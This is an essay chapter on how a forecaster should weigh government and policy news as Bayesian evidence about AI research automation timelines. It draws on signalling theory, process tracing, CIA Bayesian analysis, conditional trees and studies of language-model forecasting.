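A policy announcement matters to a well-informed forecaster mainly if the officials behind it know something she doesn't. They may have tested a model before its release, heard a confidential briefing from a company or read intelligence about a rival country's programme. If they have only read the same benchmark scores and news stories as she has, their announcement mostly repeats evidence she has already counted. A reader who hasn't followed AI at all can reasonably update more on the same news, because she can use the officials' views in place of research she hasn't done.

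A forecaster who has already seen the results that prompted a policy can usually still learn something from the policy itself. People can read the same results differently, so if competent officials find them alarming, she has some reason to reconsider her own reading. She should treat their reaction as a second opinion and weight it by how good their judgement has been.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

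Even officials who know something may not report it honestly. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and commits the sender to nothing. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such a message can convey. In their best-known example, only the sender knows the truth, which is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender wants the receiver to act as if the number were somewhat higher than it is.

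Let 0 mean that AI is very far from automating research and 1 that it is about to do so. If officials want the public to act as if the number were 0.1 higher than it is, they would exaggerate any precise statement, so nobody can believe one. They can send at most two believable messages: "low", for anything below 0.3, and "high", for anything above. "High" covers 70% of the range, so it rules out fairly little. If the officials want to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the public can learn nothing from what they say.

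A costly signal can be more informative, but only if it costs bluffers more than it costs others. Michael Spence showed this in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, some workers produce 1 unit and others produce 2, employers can't tell them apart, and education doesn't affect what anyone produces. A given amount of education costs the less productive workers twice as much. If employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else, they can set the requirement so that the extra unit of pay covers the cost of education for the more productive workers but not for the others. Only the more productive workers then get the education. If education cost everyone the same, employers could learn nothing about productivity from it, however expensive it was.

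James Fearon applied the idea to governments in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government can sink costs by paying for something now, such as moving troops to a border, or tie its hands by making a commitment that will be painful to break.

A speech about superintelligence neither sinks costs nor limits what the speaker can do later. The same is mostly true of company leaders' forecasts, although Todd scored them and found them only a little too optimistic. A budget request is close to a speech, because the legislature may refuse it, while money a government has already spent is a sunk cost. But an official who doubts that AI is near may still spend on it if the money creates jobs in politically important districts, so the forecaster has to ask what a doubter would have done. Binding rules limit a government's later choices if courts can enforce them and repeal is difficult.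 An executive order limits them only weakly, since the next president can revoke it.

Acts against the actor's own interest are usually the most informative. A company that withholds a profitable product because its own tests alarmed it gives up profit, which an unworried company would rarely do. It is still worth looking for a hidden benefit. For example, a company that asks for strict regulation may expect the rules to hurt its smaller competitors more.

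Unconvinced officials are less likely to take a costly action than to make an announcement. Suppose convinced officials pass a strict and expensive law with probability 0.2, and unconvinced ones with probability 0.02. The law then has a likelihood of 0.128 under a fast takeoff and 0.074 under a slow one, a ratio of 1.7, compared with 1.17 for the announcement. The ratio still can't exceed 2, because a costly action is only evidence of what officials believe, and they may be wrong.

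### Van Evera's tests and Bayesian process tracing

Political scientists use process tracing to explain a single case, such as a war or a reform, by looking closely at evidence of how it came about. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorted such evidence into four tests, and Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) set out what passing or failing each one implies. The tests are easiest to understand as patterns of likelihoods.

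| Test | Likelihood if the hypothesis is true | Likelihood if its rival is true | Ratio if the evidence appears | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 15 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 48 | 0.05 |

A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to survive, but many false hypotheses pass too. If A is true, leading AI companies are almost certainly still buying large amounts of computing power in 2027. They may well be doing so under C too, so continued buying would support A only a little, while a collapse in buying would nearly refute it. Passing a smoking-gun test is strong evidence for a hypothesis, though many true hypotheses fail it. For example, if a government took over a leading company's laboratory and outside inspectors confirmed that AI was running the research there, this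 would be strong evidence for an early SAR. The lack of such a takeover is only weak evidence against an early SAR, because most governments wouldn't go that far even if one happened.

Most policy events are straw-in-the-wind tests, and many are weaker than the one in the table. Collier warns against taking the categories rigidly, since the same evidence can fall under different tests depending on what the researcher already knows.

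Fairfield and Charman would drop the categories. They argue that evidence differs only in degree, and that talk of passing or failing a named test encourages the yes-or-no thinking of traditional significance testing. They ask researchers to apply Bayes' rule directly to the rival hypotheses, judging each new piece of evidence in light of the evidence already used. In an appendix, they rework one of Fairfield's published studies this way, replacing its process-tracing tests with explicit probabilities. The study covers Chile's 2005 tax reform, among other events.

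They also recommend measuring the strength of evidence in decibels, the logarithmic scale used for sound. The strength is 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, a ratio of 2 is 3 decibels, and the announcement's ratio of 1.17 is 0.7 decibels. People can barely hear a one-decibel change in loudness, and it is reasonable to give the announcement similarly little weight. The scale also discourages arguments about whether a ratio is 1.1 or 1.2.

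In *Mixing Methods* (2015), Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs proposed a different Bayesian method that combines statistics on many cases with clues from individual ones. They borrow four types of patient from medicine: those who recover only if treated, those who recover only if untreated, those who always recover and those who never do. Researchers can't see a patient's type, but they can judge how likely a clue would be for each type and update accordingly.

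For a policy event, the treatment is striking AI progress and the outcome is the announcement. If officials drafted the announcement before the striking results existed, the government would probably have made it anyway, and the ratio falls to about 1. Fairfield and Charman think the four types are an unnecessary complication when the aim is to explain one case. They seem right about the arithmetic, but asking whether the announcement would have happened anyway is a quick way to catch an inflated ratio.

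One objection is that the numbers are made up, and Fairfield and Charman largely concede it. They say that in principle two rational people with the same information must assign the same probabilities, but in practice nobody can list all their background knowledge, and numbers for complicated evidence will be partly arbitrary. They still think assigning numbers is useful, because it shows exactly which judgement two scholars disagree about and trains intuition. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, relays Humphreys's reply to the objection, which is that anyone who draws a conclusion from a case is already making these judgements, and Bayesian analysis only makes them visible.

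Another objection, which Sherry Zaks raised in 2017, is that rival explanations can be true together. An announcement may well come from both sincere alarm and industry lobbying. Fairfield and Charman deal with this by treating mixtures as separate hypotheses, such as "mostly alarm", "both about equally" and "mostly lobbying", though they admit that the boundaries are hard to define. In *Understanding Bayesianism* (2021), Charman, Fairfield and Bennett later defended the method against critics who doubted that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

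The case for estimating rough likelihood ratios for policy news is fairly good. The forecaster doesn't need to know whether a ratio is 1.1 or 1.3, and in making the estimate she will often find that an event that felt momentous can't plausibly have a ratio of 3.

### Silence as evidence

Collier teaches the four tests with "Silver Blaze", the Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears at night and the stable dog doesn't bark. Holmes concludes that the dog knew the thief. The silence is informative because a stranger would very probably have made the dog bark.

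If an announcement favours a fast takeoff, its absence must favour a slow one. In the chain above, the government makes no announcement with probability 0.58 under a fast takeoff and 0.64 under a slow one, a ratio of 0.91. Forecasters easily miss this because the news doesn't report the absence of an announcement. Someone who updates towards a fast takeoff at each announcement and ignores the months without one will drift towards a fast takeoff even if nothing has changed.

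Hearing nothing about a policy event is evidence that it didn't happen only to the extent that the forecaster would have heard about it if it had. Lifland and colleagues used this reasoning when they marked the Chinese consolidation in *AI 2027* as a miss. Suppose such a consolidation by mid-2026 had a 40% chance under A and a 20% chance under C, and that outsiders had a 75% chance of learning of it if it happened. The chance of hearing nothing is then 70% under A and 85% under C, so the likelihood ratio of A to C is 0.82. If outsiders were certain to learn of it, the ratio would be 0.75.

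Governments may also keep quiet because they are convinced. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was secret. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions about it, and congressional leaders gave it almost unlimited money while knowing almost nothing about it. If a government in scenario A would be this secretive, public silence is no evidence against A, and a highly publicized launch may be slight evidence against it.

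### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". A reader who had *AI 2027* in mind could easily read this as the US government starting to race for superintelligence.

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines government supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI agents, and to use it on problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 such problems and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them, "subject to available appropriations". Trump speaks of a race for dominance in AI and of speeding up AI development, but the order never mentions artificial general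 intelligence or superintelligence, and it provides no new funding. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that coverage was sometimes "overly centric on the AI", when the point was to use AI for science and engineering.

Much of the executive order launching the Genesis Mission was predictable. *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’* (Hendrix, 2025) traces it to the administration's AI Action Plan of summer 2025, which had promised to create the world's largest and best scientific datasets for AI. Rivalry with China and the Energy Department's ordinary interest in its own laboratories would also have led to a similar order.

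The comparison with the Manhattan Project adds little, because American politicians have made comparisons like it for decades, evidently whether or not a decisive technology was close. The Congressional Research Service wrote its 2009 report because policymakers kept citing the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme as models for energy research. Over 30 years earlier, Jimmy Carter had called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war".

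Funding would be a better signal. The Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion in 2008 dollars and took 0.4% of GDP in its peak year. The same share of today's roughly $30 trillion American GDP would be about $120 billion a year. The White House asked for about a hundredth of that, $1.2 billion, for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026) reports that both chambers of Congress rejected the request, and that a Senate draft offered about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Around 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies $2.5 billion, partly in computing and access to models, but even these commitments were far below the Manhattan Project's share of GDP.

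Taking the money from other research would have shown more commitment from the government than providing new money, because scientists would have fought it. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Gil disputes reports that his office did this, and that the mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. That aim is oddly modest for officials who expect AI far beyond human ability before 2030. By October 2026, the White House was using "Super Intelligence" in its own announcements, and the Department of Energy was presenting new Genesis awards as advancing "Super Intelligence" for science, a label it could adopt without giving anything up.

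A forecaster who knew about the Action Plan might give an order like this a 70% chance if SAR arrives by the end of 2028 and 65% if it doesn't. The ratio is about 1.1, which moves a prior of 50% to 52%. If she had described the event as "America starts a Manhattan Project for AI", she might have said 20% and 5% and moved to 80%, almost entirely because she was judging something that didn't happen.

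### "The government knows"

In March 2025 the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, formerly the top AI adviser in the Biden White House. The New York Times' description of the episode, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, begins with the claim that AGI would arrive in a couple of years. Klein had heard this from people in AI laboratories, outside researchers and former officials. He thought Buchanan worth hearing partly because Buchanan had no connection to an AI company.

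In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, argued that companies profit when people believe AGI is close, and that they had persuaded officials who lacked technical expertise. He said Klein gave little reason for his view except that people in industry and government had told him so. If Marcus is right, the officials' beliefs depended heavily on what companies told them, and companies would have said much the same whether or not AGI was close. He also complained that the interview left out contrary evidence, such as the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and he saw almost no chance of AGI within two to three years.

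Marcus's technical case relied on the weaknesses of early-2025 models and looks less convincing after the progress since then. His point about sources doesn't depend on that case. Even if the companies were right about AGI, officials repeating their claims would have added almost no evidence for anyone who had already heard them from the companies.

Buchanan may have known more than that, since he had held a senior post with access to intelligence. But when he explained how someone could expect AGI soon, he spoke of looking at the technology and drawing "the lines on the graph". Well-informed forecasters had been extrapolating similar trends for years. If that was the main basis for his belief, learning that he held it gives them little new evidence.

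The interview is even weaker evidence because Buchanan contacted Klein himself. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, a newsletter post by Timothy B. Lee, describes him as trying to persuade journalists and policymakers to take the possibility seriously. Officials who think AGI is imminent have an urgent reason to call a columnist that those who think it is decades away lack, so a columnist who judges by the calls he receives will overestimate how widely officials share the belief.

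Readers also disagreed about what Buchanan meant. He had called for "intellectual humility", which Marcus took as doubt about the date. Klein wrote to Marcus that Buchanan probably meant uncertainty about what to do, and Marcus conceded that Klein might be right. The difference matters because an adviser who doubts the date gives less support to an early SAR than one who is sure of the date but unsure of the policy.

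On LessWrong, commenters under *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* disputed the title. One argued that a government that really knew would already be nationalising or banning the technology, so its inaction showed that it didn't. That argument is only as strong as its assumption that convinced officials act decisively. Buchanan, the former adviser whose interview the post excerpts, gave another explanation. He said his team was laying foundations for something it expected to arrive after it left office. Other commenters noted that the interview described an administration that had already gone, and that a government is too large and divided to "know" anything so complicated. They were right that the event was narrower than its title, since it consisted of one former adviser saying he expected AGI soon.

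Someone new to the subject might think a top adviser would be convinced with probability 0.7 if SAR arrives by the end of 2028 and 0.5 if it doesn't. If convinced advisers say so publicly 60% of the time and unconvinced ones 2% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a public statement is about 1.4. A forecaster who already knew the trends would expect advisers to find them persuasive in either case, and might say 0.65 and 0.6, which gives a ratio of about 1.1. To justify a much higher ratio, she would need reason to think Buchanan had seen evidence she hadn't.

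## Getting likelihood judgements from experts, crowds and language models

A forecaster doesn't have to judge every likelihood herself. A former official may know far better than she does when governments order emergency reviews, and by asking several people she can see how much a likelihood ratio depends on who estimates it. People judge some of the quantities in Bayes' rule much better than others, so it matters which ones she asks for.

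### Four ways to ask

Suppose a government might announce an emergency review of automated AI research within the next year. The forecaster asks an expert how strongly the announcement would favour scenario A (SAR by the end of 2028 and a takeoff of under a year) over the other scenarios. To use made-up numbers, say the expert gives A a 25% chance, and puts the chance of an announcement at 60% if A is true and 20% if it isn't. The overall chance of an announcement is then 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%, or 30%.

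The forecaster can put her question to him in four ways.

| Question | Answer that fits his views | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| After the announcement, how likely is A? | 50% | Moving too little from the prior |
| How likely is the announcement if A is true, and if A is false? | 60% and 20% | Giving the probability of A instead |
| How many times more likely is the announcement if A is true? | 3 | Giving the new odds on A instead |
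| How likely is A if the announcement comes, and if it doesn't? | 50% and 14% | Leaving A at 25% if it doesn't come |

Asking an expert for the posterior directly is quickest, but the answer combines his prior, his reading of the news and his mental arithmetic, so nobody can tell which of them to question. Asking for the two likelihoods makes him imagine each kind of world in turn, but he may reverse the condition and estimate how probable the hypothesis is given the news, instead of how probable the news is given the hypothesis. In *Probabilistic Reasoning in Clinical Medicine* (1982), David Eddy described asking doctors how likely a woman was to have breast cancer after a positive X-ray. Most of them said about 75%. The correct answer was about 8%, because although the test detected about 80% of cancers, cancer was rare among such patients and false alarms were fairly common.

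A single ratio is convenient for rare events, but an expert can give one without considering why the event might happen if A is false. The last format, a pair of conditional probabilities, only works before the event. People also tend to answer it as if someone had deliberately caused the event, which is a different question.

Because all four answers come from the same few numbers, the forecaster can check them against each other. If the announcement comes, prior odds of 1 to 3 and a ratio of 3 give even odds, or 50%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 40% ÷ 80%, or 0.5, and the probability falls to 14%. Weighted by the chances of an announcement (30%) and of none (70%), these two probabilities average 25%, which matches the prior, as it must.

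If the expert had said that A would stay at 25% without an announcement, the weighted average would be 32.5%, which contradicts his prior. If he had given a ratio of 3 but a posterior of 40%, the posterior would imply a ratio of only 2. In either case the forecaster should show him the conflict and let him decide which answer to change, although consistent answers can still be wrong.

### Edwards's experiments

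When an expert's ratio and posterior disagree, research from the 1960s gives some reason to trust the ratio. In 1962 the psychologist Ward Edwards proposed a system he called probabilistic information processing (PIP), in which people would estimate how much more likely each new report was under one hypothesis than under another, and a computer would multiply the ratios.

Edwards thought this necessary because people revise their opinions too little, a tendency he called conservatism. In a typical experiment, one bag contains 700 red and 300 blue poker chips, and another contains 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter chooses a bag at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones, replacing each chip before drawing the next. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip by 3/7. Four of the red chips cancel the four blue ones, leaving odds of (7/3)^4,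 or about 30 to 1. The probability of the mostly red bag is therefore 97%, but Edwards reported in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968) that people typically say 70% to 80%.

Psychologists disagreed about whether people are conservative because they underestimate what each chip shows, combine the chips badly, or avoid extreme numbers when they answer. Edwards favoured the second explanation. PIP can work only if he was at least partly right, since a computer that multiplies underestimated ratios will also give an answer that is too low. The way people answer does seem to matter, because Phillips and Edwards found in *Conservatism in a Simple Probability Inference Task* (1966) that people were less conservative when they gave odds than when they gave probabilities.

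*Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, Phillips, Hays and Goodman, 1968) reports the main test of PIP. Participants acted as operators of a warning system in an imaginary strategic conflict of the 1970s. The PIP group estimated likelihood ratios, which a computer combined, while three other groups combined the evidence in their heads. When PIP gave odds of 99 to 1, the next best group gave only about 4.5 to 1 on the same evidence.

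The experiment showed that PIP reached bolder conclusions, but it couldn't show whether they were more accurate, because nobody could calculate the correct odds for an imaginary conflict. Multiplication also magnifies any error in the ratios. Suppose ten independent reports each have a true ratio of 1.2, and an analyst judges each to be 1.5. The true combined ratio is about 6, but the computed ratio will be about 58. The ratio is the hardest part to get right with policy news, whereas everyone can work out that it is 7/3 with poker chips. Later researchers also found that people over-react to some kinds of evidence.

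### The CIA's trials

The CIA tried the same division of work on real political events. Jack Zlotnick described early experiments in *A Theorem for Prediction* (1967) and explained in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972) what he and his colleagues had learned since. An analyst gave starting odds, for example on whether a war was imminent, and then judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item of evidence. A computer stored and updated the odds.

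Zlotnick thought this made analysts less defensive, because they had to assume each hypothesis in turn and so didn't have to defend their earlier conclusions every time a report arrived. Critics objected that analysts would never agree on exact figures. Supporters replied that analysts disagreed just as much when they used words instead.

The method was harder to test than to use. The CIA could apply it to past crises, but the testers knew how those had ended and had to reconstruct what analysts thought at the time. Testing it on current events avoided that problem, but major surprises are rare, so a test could run for years without including the kind the method was supposed to warn of. Charles Fisk's comparison of Bayesian and conventional warning on the Sino-Soviet border dispute, published in the same issue of the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (Vol. 16, No. 2) as Zlotnick's article,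 has this limitation. The two countries fought on their border in 1969 but never went to full-scale war, so the case could show whether a method avoided false alarms but not whether it would have warned of an attack.

*Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* (1976), by Nicholas Schweitzer, describes the most developed trial, which was in regular use and covered three series of reports, on a possible North Vietnamese offensive, war between the Soviet Union and China, and war between Israel and its neighbours. For the Middle East, analysts began by dividing 100% among four hypotheses about the next 30 days: no major hostilities, an attack led by Syria, an attack by Israel, or Egypt disavowing its disengagement agreement. Schweitzer admitted that two of these could be true together and that the four did not cover every possibility.

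In each round, the analysts first sent in any evidence they thought relevant, describing each item in a sentence or two. A coordinator merged the items into one list and removed the contributors' names. By the next day, each analyst, working alone, had estimated how likely every item was under every hypothesis. The published report showed the resulting probabilities on a line chart, along with the range of opinion and the evidence.

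Schweitzer gave a simplified example with two hypotheses. An analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that Israel is planning a major attack on Syria. Israel's finance minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks such a statement would be 99% likely if Israel is planning an attack and 80% likely if it isn't, so hearing it raises his probability that an attack is planned from 10% to 12%.

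That is a sensible response to one vague speech. But analysts were looking for signs of war when they chose which items to submit. Ten similar speeches would raise the analyst's estimate from 10% to 48% if he treated them as independent.

Readers liked the reports, although Schweitzer suspected that they might have liked the short format and clear charts more than the method. He found that some analysts were slightly tempted to adjust their figures when they disliked where the results were heading, so he kept individual estimates on the main questions anonymous. Analysts who wanted recognition could put their names to a separate chart of hunches.

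Several problems help explain why the method didn't spread. It required a coordinator and a group of analysts, and its reports were at least three days old when they reached readers. Evidence also loses value as it ages, for example when a government gives an assurance one month and changes its policy the next, so analysts had to keep reviewing the ratios stored in the computer. Analysts also had to judge the accuracy of reports from doubtful sources, and they found these reports easier to believe when they already accepted the hypothesis.

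The method could also fail when it mattered most. Zlotnick imagines a large country that has been threatening a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. By then, an analyst who doubts there will be an invasion already expects extreme pressure on the neighbour, and troop movements fit that expectation almost as well as they fit an invasion. His likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the computer gives no warning. Zlotnick concedes that Bayes' rule only corrects how analysts combine evidence, while much of the difficulty lies in judging each item.

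Zlotnick found a useful way to handle events that influence what they are evidence about. President Kennedy warned the Soviet Union in 1962 not to put strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst who asked only when Kennedy was most likely to give such a warning would take it as a sign that missiles were coming, even though the warning was meant to deter them. Zlotnick had analysts assume 1-to-1 odds on missiles before the warning and estimate the odds after it. Those new odds equal the likelihood ratio, so the computer could use them directly. The drawback is that analysts are again giving opinions about the hypothesis, which PIP was designed to avoid.

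### Conditional trees

The CIA's analysts judged whatever evidence arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out in advance which evidence would be worth waiting for. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as the population falling below 5,000. It works as follows:

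1. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability of the final outcome.
2. The expert suggests events that could happen by an early date, such as 2030, that are at least 10% likely and that would change this probability a lot.
3. The expert picks the best one and gives a new probability for the final outcome, assuming the event happens.
4. The interviewer repeats this for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, so that the events form branches of a tree.
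5. Question writers turn each event into a question with a clear yes-or-no answer.
6. Forecasters estimate how likely each event is and how likely the final outcome would be if it happened.

These two estimates and the forecaster's prior determine the scenario's probability if the event doesn't happen, so the survey software could catch impossible answers. For example, if an event is 60% likely and would raise scenario A to 50%, then A must already be at least 30% likely. A forecaster who had given A 25% would have to change at least one of the three numbers.

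To score a question, McCaslin and colleagues calculate how much of a forecaster's uncertainty its answer would remove on average. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when she is certain and 1 when a yes-or-no outcome has a 50% chance. For a probability p, the formula is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In the emergency review example, the prior of 25% has an entropy of 0.81. The announcement would raise the probability to 50%, with an entropy of 1, and its absence would lower it to 14%, with an entropy of 0.59. The announcement has a 30% chance of coming and a 70% chance of not coming, so the weighted average entropy is 0.71. Knowing whether it came would therefore remove about 0.10 of the 0.81, which is a score of 12%.

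A rare event scores badly even if it would be very revealing. An event with a 1% chance under A and a 0.1% chance otherwise has a likelihood ratio of 10 but a score of only about 0.3%. Forecasters can therefore use the score to choose which questions to follow, but they need the likelihood ratio to decide how far to update if the event happens.

In the AI risk study, interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. The researchers reduced these to a shortlist with the help of one-minute forecasts, and then asked eight sceptical superforecasters and 11 experts who were worried about AI to give more careful answers. The average superforecaster put the risk of extinction at about 0.25%, and the average expert put it at 17%. These are some of the average scores:

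| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people unintentionally and the global response doesn't reduce the risk | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2030, the US and China both spend heavily on AI and cooperate little, or private investment is very high with no dominant company | 0.26% | 0.37% |
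| Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% | Not asked |
| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned with human aims | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 scored, on average, nine times as high as popular questions from forecasting websites. Those that would resolve later scored eleven times as high, but that difference could have been due to chance.

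The individual scores are much less reliable. The 3.55% average comes largely from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two shortlisted questions within either group. The shortlisting also worked poorly for the experts. Colleagues had stood in for them at that stage, and a question the researchers had picked at random from the low-scoring half later came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

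The low scores for government spending and computing restrictions are consistent with most policy events being weak evidence, but the scores are about extinction, not timelines. Restrictions might be a sign that AI is advancing dangerously fast and also make it less dangerous, so their effects on the estimated chance of extinction could cancel out. They might still be evidence about when SAR will arrive.

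The two groups also looked for different kinds of evidence. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, which covers a related study by the institute, sceptics would mostly respond to lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment. A forecaster who interviews only one group will therefore probably get indicators that the other finds uninformative.

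Anyone can now try the last question format. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lists four of the most informative events and includes a question on the probability of extinction in combination with each.

### Linking short-range questions to long-range scenarios

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University approached the same problem with an index. In *Future Indices* (2020), Page, Aiken and Murdick start with long-range scenarios that matter to policymakers, identify the trends that would lead towards each one, and choose measurable indicators of each trend. Trade between the United States and China, for example, might be an indicator of tension between them. A crowd forecasts the indicators over the next few months or years. CSET compares these forecasts with projections from past data, and experts judge how much weight each indicator deserves. The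 resulting index shows whether the crowd expects the world to move towards a scenario.

This method gives policymakers an early signal, and the short-range forecasts can be scored within a few years. But the weight an expert gives an indicator isn't a likelihood ratio, because an indicator can be highly relevant to a scenario and still have nearly the same value in rival scenarios.

If the forecaster has conditional probabilities for scenario A, she can use the crowd's estimate to update her probability for A more precisely. Suppose the crowd raises its estimate that the emergency review will be announced from 30% to 60%. If A has a 50% chance with the announcement and a 14% chance without it, her new probability for A is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 14%, or about 36%. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out this rule in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). It assumes that whatever changed the crowd's estimate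 is evidence about A only because it makes the announcement more likely.

If the announcement then comes, she should move to 50%. If she multiplied her new odds by 3 instead, she would reach 62.5%, because she would be counting part of the announcement twice.

### When to ask, and how to pool the answers

Experts should write down their ratios before the event whenever they can. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told judged that ending more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. An expert who originally gave the emergency review likelihoods of 60% and 20% might remember them as 80% and 50% once it had happened, which would reduce the ratio from 3 to 1.6. Nobody can do this for every possible announcement, but a forecaster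 can do it for scheduled summits, pending bills and orders that seem likely.

Some experts prefer words to numbers, but people can mean very different things by the same phrase. The CIA's Sherman Kent recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that colleagues who had agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility" meant anything from 20% to 80%. A verbal scale should therefore attach a number to every phrase. Standard scales are too coarse for policy news. Kass and Raftery describe any ratio between 1 and 3 as barely worth mentioning, and most policy events would fall in that range. A finer scale might use "hardly any" (1.1), "slight" (1.25), "some" (1.5), "moderate" (2) and "fairly strong" (3), with the reciprocals of these numbers for evidence against the scenario.

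It is best to collect the first answers separately, so that a senior or confident person doesn't influence the others. The group can then see all the answers and reasons without names, discuss them and answer again. This is the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed and Schweitzer adapted. The reasons are often more useful than the new numbers. For example, one person may know that the minister promised the review months ago, and everyone should then lower their ratio.

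Getting experts to take part can be difficult. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used the Delphi method to choose research priorities. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part and 12 completed the second round. McCaslin and colleagues also found that experts were more willing to suggest questions than to estimate probabilities for them.

The forecaster can pool the ratios by taking their geometric mean, which is the same as averaging their logarithms. Unlike the ordinary average, the geometric mean gives a consistent result whichever way round the question is asked. Suppose three experts say that an event is 1, 2 and 8 times as likely under A as under C. The geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 8, or about 2.5, and the ordinary average is about 3.7. If the forecaster asks about C against A instead, the same opinions become 1, 0.5 and 0.125. Their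 geometric mean is about 0.4, which still corresponds to 2.5 for A against C, but their ordinary average is 0.54, which corresponds to only 1.8.

Averaging log odds also gives the forecaster the same result whether she pools the experts' priors and likelihood ratios and then updates, or lets each expert update and then pools the posteriors. Ordinary averages of probabilities don't have this property.

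An extreme answer can still dominate. If one expert says that an event was impossible under C, his ratio is infinite, and no average can correct that. The forecaster should ask him whether he really means impossible, and report the range alongside the pooled figure. McCaslin and colleagues chose ordinary averages for their scores, which let single respondents dominate, because an unusual answer in a small sample might represent a real body of opinion.

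Some forecasters pool probabilities and then push the result further from 50%. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää et al., 2014) showed that this can improve accuracy, since each person may hold information that the others lack. There is much less reason to do this with likelihood ratios for a public announcement. If three experts have all read the same text and each gives a ratio of 2, the pooled ratio should be about 2, not the 8 that comes from multiplying them.

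### Language models as judges

Language models can answer hundreds of such questions at little cost, but most of the evidence so far is about how well they forecast events, which isn't quite the same skill. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions whose answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. They compared a plain request for a probability with 37 other prompts, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

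One prompt told the model to start with a prior, update it on each piece of information using Bayes' rule, and end with a posterior. This worsened the Brier score by 0.030, which is substantial given that the models' averages were between 0.21 and 0.23. It also produced the most extreme forecasts of any prompt, averaging 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. Unlike Edwards's participants, who updated too little, these models apparently updated too much. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have imitated the form of Bayesian reasoning without actually doing it.

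A second experiment added two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, and longer prompts. One prompt, written by superforecasters, was close to a conditional tree. The model had to give odds for an event, think of two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each was true, and then settle on a final answer. This prompt made the score 0.023 worse. It didn't require the model to estimate how likely the related statements were or what would follow if they were false, so a model could raise its forecast for every striking possibility it thought of and never lower it when the possibility was remote.

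Asking for the historical frequency of similar events, or for how often the event would happen in 100 similar cases, improved scores by 0.011 to 0.014. These gains were not statistically significant in the main test, although they were in a simpler one.

These results are a good reason not to tell a model to "think like a Bayesian" and then accept its posterior. They are weaker evidence about Edwards's division of work, because each model had to choose the evidence, judge it and do the arithmetic in a single reply. The models are also old now.

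Newer models forecast policy events considerably better. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,499 questions about late 2025, about a third of which concerned regulation, government action or public policy. The models used web research gathered by AI agents. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 and GPT-5 had 0.149, where lower is better. Always answering 29%, roughly the share of events that happened, would have scored about 0.21. In a further test, splitting questions into smaller ones improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132.

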